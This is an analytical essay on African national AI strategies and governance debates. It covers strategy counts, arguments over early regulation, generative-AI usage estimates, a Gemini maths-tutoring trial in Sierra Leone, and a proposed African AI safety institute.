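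Ghana has moved from a draft to a ten-year strategy approved by its Cabinet, and the government set the official launch for 24 April 2026, according to News Ghana. By then, South Africa had moved from a discussion document to a draft national AI policy, which it opened for public comment. A draft gives companies and citizens specific proposals to debate, but it does not yet commit the government to anything. Zambia will soon need a new strategy because its current one expires this month.

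The number of African AI strategies depends on what one counts. Soon after the five-country review came out in March 2025, Abdella and Alayande counted at least eight adopted national strategies, with five more in preparation. That September, Munga and Quansah (2025), in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, counted 15 published national documents: 12 strategies and three policies. They found little difference in practice between the two types.

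Zimbabwe has since added a national strategy, which it launched on 13 March 2026, according to Kassouwi (2026) in *Zimbabwe Targets AI-Driven Growth Under New National Strategy*. Kassouwi also notes that the country ranks 149th of 193 in a UN index of digital government. Zimbabwe's strategy brings the total to at least 16 published national strategies and policies, or 17 with Ghana's, unless Munga and Quansah had already counted Ghana's earlier draft. The total excludes Gabon's strategy, which is unfinished.

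These modest totals depend partly on judgement. Munga and Quansah include Nigeria's 2024 text, which the five-country review calls a draft. They treat Lesotho's strategy as a draft, while Abdella and Alayande list it as published. They also say that Namibia published a strategy in early 2025, whereas Tech Labari still listed it as being drafted that October. The totals also count plans with and without budgets equally. Of the 20 countries that Tech Labari examined, more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with money, laws or a system for monitoring results.

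## Whether to regulate, adopt or build capacity first

Abdella and Alayande come close to saying that governments might do better to put their effort elsewhere if they so often write AI strategies they can't pay for. This is in the last two paragraphs of their article for the Global Center on AI Governance, under the heading "Premature focus on AI?"

### The case against a premature focus

Abdella and Alayande argue that states should use targeted rules for problems specific to AI, such as liability, and otherwise include AI in broader plans for technology and national development. They give three reasons. Many African countries have built AI strategies on top of digital plans that they never carried out. The effort to put AI into every sector crowds out other digital technologies that are useful now or could be. And the world's attention may later move from AI to some other technology.

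They still want rules on AI, with stronger ones in health and education, and they do not tell governments to wait. A country could follow their advice by passing a law on AI liability next year without ever adopting an AI strategy. Suppose its health ministry wants software that reads chest X-rays. The ministry would include the software in its ordinary plan, along with the X-ray machines and the electricity supply, and the liability law would determine who pays when the software misses a tumour.

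Earlier in the same article, they argue that a separate AI strategy shows the government's commitment, sets priorities for spending and gives the country a stake in global negotiations. They add that clear guidelines on ethics and regulation reassure investors, and that a government can use the strategy to set out an industrial policy for AI, a subject Alayande later wrote about alone.

Setting priorities and attracting investors are weaker reasons to write a strategy than diplomacy and industrial policy. A strategy without a budget sets priorities only on paper, and investors can rely more on a law than on a plan that the next minister may drop. Negotiators, however, need a position to defend, and a general technology plan seldom specifies which AI firms or data centres to support. Kenya and South Africa have AI companies of their own, so they have more reason to write a strategy than a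 country that will mostly use foreign systems.

### Unfinished plans and crowded-out technologies

Many digital plans remain unfinished. According to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship, many African public bodies have yet to digitise their health records, court files and property registers. AI can make little use of these records while they are on paper. Kimumwe, writing for the digital policy organisation CIPESA, counts 40 African countries with data protection laws but only 16 that have ratified the Malabo Convention, and blames political leaders for letting such commitments lapse.

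But the unfinished plans were mostly broad digital plans, the kind Abdella and Alayande recommend. If a government lacked the money or staff to carry out its last digital plan, adding AI to the next one won't provide them. Their advice helps only if separate AI strategies do crowd out other work.

Abdella and Alayande offer little evidence for that claim. They name no programme that lost money to AI, and a strategy with no budget can't divert much money. It can still take up the time of the few officials who understand technology, and foreign donors may prefer to pay for AI than for, say, a land registry. Testing the claim would require comparing budgets and staff time before and after a strategy, which they don't attempt.

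Brookings published a similar warning that Africa's greatest risk is joining the AI revolution too early. It compares this to what happened in countries that imported factories before they had skilled workers, suppliers and customers. The comparison fits building AI better than using it, because a factory cannot run without suppliers, but a farmer can use a foreign crop-disease app as soon as it is installed on a phone.

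### AI use in 2026

The suggestion that attention might move elsewhere was reasonable in early 2025 but looks weak now. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half of 2025. In the Global South, the share rose from 13.1 to 15.4 per cent. TechCentral highlights the report's figures for South Africa (23.1 per cent), Egypt (14.8), Nigeria (10.1) and Kenya (8.7). Nigeria has more than 100 million people of working age, so its share amounts to over ten million users.

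These figures are rough. Microsoft starts from activity on its own platforms and adjusts for devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft assigns a regional average to countries with too little data, including many in Sub-Saharan Africa. For Kenya, Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* contrasts Microsoft's estimate of 8.7 per cent with 97.5 per cent in a survey by the research company GWI, which uses a much broader definition of AI use. *How AI is impacting policy processes and outcomes in Africa* (Asiegbu and Okolo, 2024) cites a Stanford report in which 27 per cent of Kenyans used ChatGPT every day.

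Microsoft's data nonetheless partly support the concern about foundations. South Africa leads the continent in AI use with only a draft AI policy, while Kenya has a strategy and is far behind, so a strategy is clearly not what gets people to use AI. Microsoft attributes the gap between rich and poor countries to electricity, internet access and digital skills. Its figures suggest that internet access explains part of the gap. About 66 per cent of people in the Global South are online, against 90 per cent in the Global North. Among those online, roughly 23 per cent in the South and 31 per cent in the North use generative AI. The overall gap is wider, at 15.4 against 27.5 per cent.

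A better reason for caution is that AI changes too fast for a multi-year plan. During a school trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model pupils were using with a newer one after six weeks.

### The Sierra Leone trial

That trial is useful evidence on whether a poor country can benefit from AI before it has reliable power and internet access. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind and an education organisation called Fab AI ran it in 12 government-supported schools from October to December 2025, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older. They randomly chose half the maths classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks leading questions instead of giving answers. Teachers planned the lessons themselves and were asked to use Gemini in two of the four weekly maths periods for eight weeks, with students working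 in pairs at a tablet or computer. The other classes had their usual lessons.

Maths scores in the Gemini classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations higher than in the others, after adjusting for students' starting scores. That gain would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, and Google equates it to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice as large.

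Stronger students gained the most. Google's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started equally far below. All of the benefit was in grade 8, and grade 7 students with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* and acknowledged the need for tools that most help students who are behind.

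The organisers also had to work around the schools' poor infrastructure. They stationed a field monitor at every school to charge devices and fix faults, but nine of the 16 to 20 teachers in the focus groups still raised problems with the internet or power. A ministry that wanted to offer Gemini in every school would have to pay for similar support or accept that the lessons might work less well.

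The trial is evidence against requiring a country to finish its infrastructure before using AI. It is compatible with what Abdella and Alayande recommend, because the education ministry authorised it as a way to teach maths and teachers fitted it to the existing curriculum. No class used tablets with ordinary maths software, so the trial can't show whether a simpler technology would have done as well, and it leaves open whether AI crowds out better options.

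### Development goals and testable rules

Putting AI into development plans also carries a risk. Ugwumba (2026) argues in *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance* that "development" can justify both sides of almost any dispute. A government can use it both to invite foreign technology companies in and to warn against their influence. Ugwumba's main example is Nigeria, where Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create the workshop that developed the AI strategy. The strategy also drew on a Google report that recommends cloud-first policies, which would benefit Google's cloud business. Officials who think of these companies as development partners may forget that they also have to regulate them.

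Ugwumba would replace vague aims with checkable duties, such as the same minimum wage for outsourced AI workers as for people in equivalent domestic jobs. This is a good argument for the targeted rules that Abdella and Alayande want. It is a weaker argument against development plans in general, since they can also set goals that are easy to check, such as connecting 500 schools by 2028.

### Rival views on early regulation

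Gitau and Kitonga (2024) argue in *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa* that governments need a functioning AI industry before they can regulate it well. They find Africa short of data, computing power, trained people and viable markets, and note that sub-Saharan Africa had none of the 500 most powerful commercially available computers. They want policymakers to work on these shortages first, and they think privacy and data protection law is enough for now. They fear that strict rules would stifle the industry while it is still small. Gitau runs Qhala, a digital innovation company, so she has an interest in light regulation but also knows the problems such firms face.

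Their argument is strongest against rules for developers, because a small Kenyan firm can't afford the compliance staff that Google can. It is weaker against rules for hospitals and police forces, which can harm people with AI built in any country. Data protection law also has gaps. If an app gives a farmer bad advice about a crop disease, the mistake may have nothing to do with personal data. Brookings' *Reforming data regulation to advance AI governance in Africa* treats data law as a route to AI regulation but calls for reforms, including protection for the workers who label data for AI systems.

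*Looking into the crystal ball*, Musoni's 2023 essay for the European think tank ECDPM, addresses most directly whether to regulate now or wait. Musoni would hold off on AI-specific laws. In the meantime, governments should pass data protection laws where none exist, give regulators money and independence, set fines high enough to deter foreign companies, and test AI in regulatory sandboxes. Musoni's example is Worldcoin, which offered Kenyans about $49 in tokens for a scan of their eyes. The Kenyan authorities were able to suspend the project pending an investigation without an AI law.

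Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, agrees that data protection and public purchasing rules already regulate AI, but thinks African states lack the power to make foreign companies obey them. Sidney proposes that states share purchasing standards, so that a company that ignores the rules could lose several markets at once.

Asiegbu and Okolo think states can both regulate AI and teach people to use it well, and must improve schools, health care and infrastructure at the same time, because governments are already adopting surveillance technology and companies are already sending data work to East Africa. Like Abdella and Alayande, they want to connect AI policy to wider work on privacy, security and human rights. But they also want comprehensive national AI strategies, and see no conflict between the two aims. The weakness of their position is that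 doing everything at once is hardest for the states with the fewest officials.

In the June 2026 article that Stuff republished, Yilma and Mutung'u have no doubt that Africa needs AI legislation. They object to the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills because both adopt the European Union's approach, which bans the most dangerous uses of AI and sets requirements for others. In their view, that approach suits countries with mature markets, well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. They say African lawmakers should first find out how companies and governments use AI, who controls the data, and who suffers when a system fails. Until better rules exist, they want governments to seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as health care.

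The moratorium would have a drawback. Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer, and where specialists are scarce, a patient who loses AI screening may get none.

### Disagreements of fact and value

Nearly all these writers agree that African states struggle to enforce technology law, but they disagree about what would happen if states passed more of it. Gitau and Kitonga expect early rules to stifle local firms, but they don't name an African firm that closed or moved because of such rules. Yilma and Mutung'u worry that nobody will enforce new laws, in which case the laws would do little to harm firms or benefit anyone else. Researchers could test both predictions if Kenya or Ethiopia passes its bill.

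Better evidence would not fully settle the question, which is partly about values. Suppose a screening tool finds many cancers but misses some that a doctor would have caught. Whether to allow it depends partly on how one weighs harm from a machine against harm from having no test. Gitau and Kitonga prioritize the growth of an African industry, while Yilma and Mutung'u prioritize the people who would bear the risks. Yilma and Mutung'u also want African states to write their own rules, though they don't consider the European approach inherently bad.

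### The African agenda for AI safety

Alayande has also signed a call for new institutions devoted entirely to AI. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability.

The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its researchers found relevant government frameworks, government actions or work by non-state actors in 11 of 41 African countries, and all three only in Kenya. The bar was low, since a country could be counted because of a project outside government, and part of Kenya's evidence was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy. But the index's data stop in 2023, so the figure misses anything more recent. Seven of the paper's 25 authors work at the centre that produces the index.

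Segun and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic harm, following the International AI Safety Report of 2025. Malicious use includes surveillance, election disinformation, fraud, sexual deepfakes and attacks with AI-enabled weapons. Malfunctions include errors by systems trained mostly on Western data, and diagnostic tools that stop working in a power cut. Systemic harms include the loss of call-centre jobs, data centres' heavy water use, and electronic waste.

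The evidence for these risks is uneven. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election, a clear case of misuse. But the rumours that led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks in 2018 and 2020 spread before ChatGPT existed, so they are weak evidence of AI's risks. The authors also define AI safety as a field concerned with the most advanced models, but include facial recognition and discarded hardware, which would give their proposed institutions a great deal to cover.

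Their action plan has five parts:

- a human rights-based approach to AI policy that protects the most vulnerable people;
- an African AI Safety Institute;
- public education about AI;
- an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test AI models built in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments develop policy. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced models. When the paper came out, Kenya belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes, but no African country had an institute of its own. The paper doesn't include a cost estimate.

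### Whether a safety institute would be premature

Abdella and Alayande also favor an African AI safety and security institute. They think Kenya could have used its strategy to call for one, though they acknowledge the constraints. Since the proposal appears in both texts, it probably reflects Alayande's own view.

A shared institute to test AI systems can be consistent with the warning against a premature focus on AI. Abdella and Alayande want rules for AI-specific risks, and regulators can't apply such rules well unless somebody can test the systems. Few data protection offices could do that alone, and one shared institute should cost less than 55 national ones. Segun and colleagues also propose building on existing data protection and cybercrime laws, which is close to the article's advice.

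Other parts of the plan fit less well with Abdella and Alayande's views. The forum's ten-year mandate is based on the assumption that AI will keep the world's attention, which they doubt. The institute would also compete for the continent's few AI specialists, so it could cause some of the crowding out they fear.

An African AI safety institute would be easiest to justify if it began by testing systems that Africans already use, for example by checking whether a health chatbot gives safe answers in Hausa or Oromo. Institutes elsewhere have less reason to do this work. Evaluating the most advanced models would take far more computing power, and Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. It would also partly repeat what the British institute and others already do.
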